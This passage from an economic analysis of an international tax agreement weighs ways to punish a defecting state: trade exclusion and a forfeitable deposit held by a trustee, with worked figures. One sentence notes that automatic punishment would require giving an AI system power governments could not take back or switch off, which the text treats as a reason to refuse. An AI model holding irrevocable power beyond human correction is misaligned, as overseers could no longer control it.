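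Automatic punishment solves a different problem, which is that the excluders may refuse to bear their own losses. In the earlier trade model without trade costs, excluders unwilling to lose more than 10 percent of their income would stop excluding a defector once it had 41 percent of world output. Exclusion would still cost the defector 16 percent of its income at that point. If the excluders could not back out, the threat would deter a defector that gains 5 percent from a low tax until its share of world output reached the 77 percent found earlier.

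Governments would have good reasons to refuse such an arrangement. At the upper end of that range, exclusion would cost them 26 percent of their income, even if a false alarm triggered it. They would also have to give an AI system power that they could not take back, because if they kept a way to switch it off, the defector could expect them to use it.

Each member could deposit money or shares with a trustee and forfeit them if it broke the agreement. This is less dangerous because the states that enforce the forfeit lose nothing. For the small state in the example, which gains $4.2 billion a year by leaving, the deposit would have to be about $84 billion at a discount rate of 5 percent, or 28 times its annual revenue under the common tax. The other members might have to lend it most of that, and a loan deters the state only if they can still collect the debt after it leaves. The deposit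 would also have to grow whenever leaving became more attractive, and the trustee would have to keep it beyond the defector's reach.
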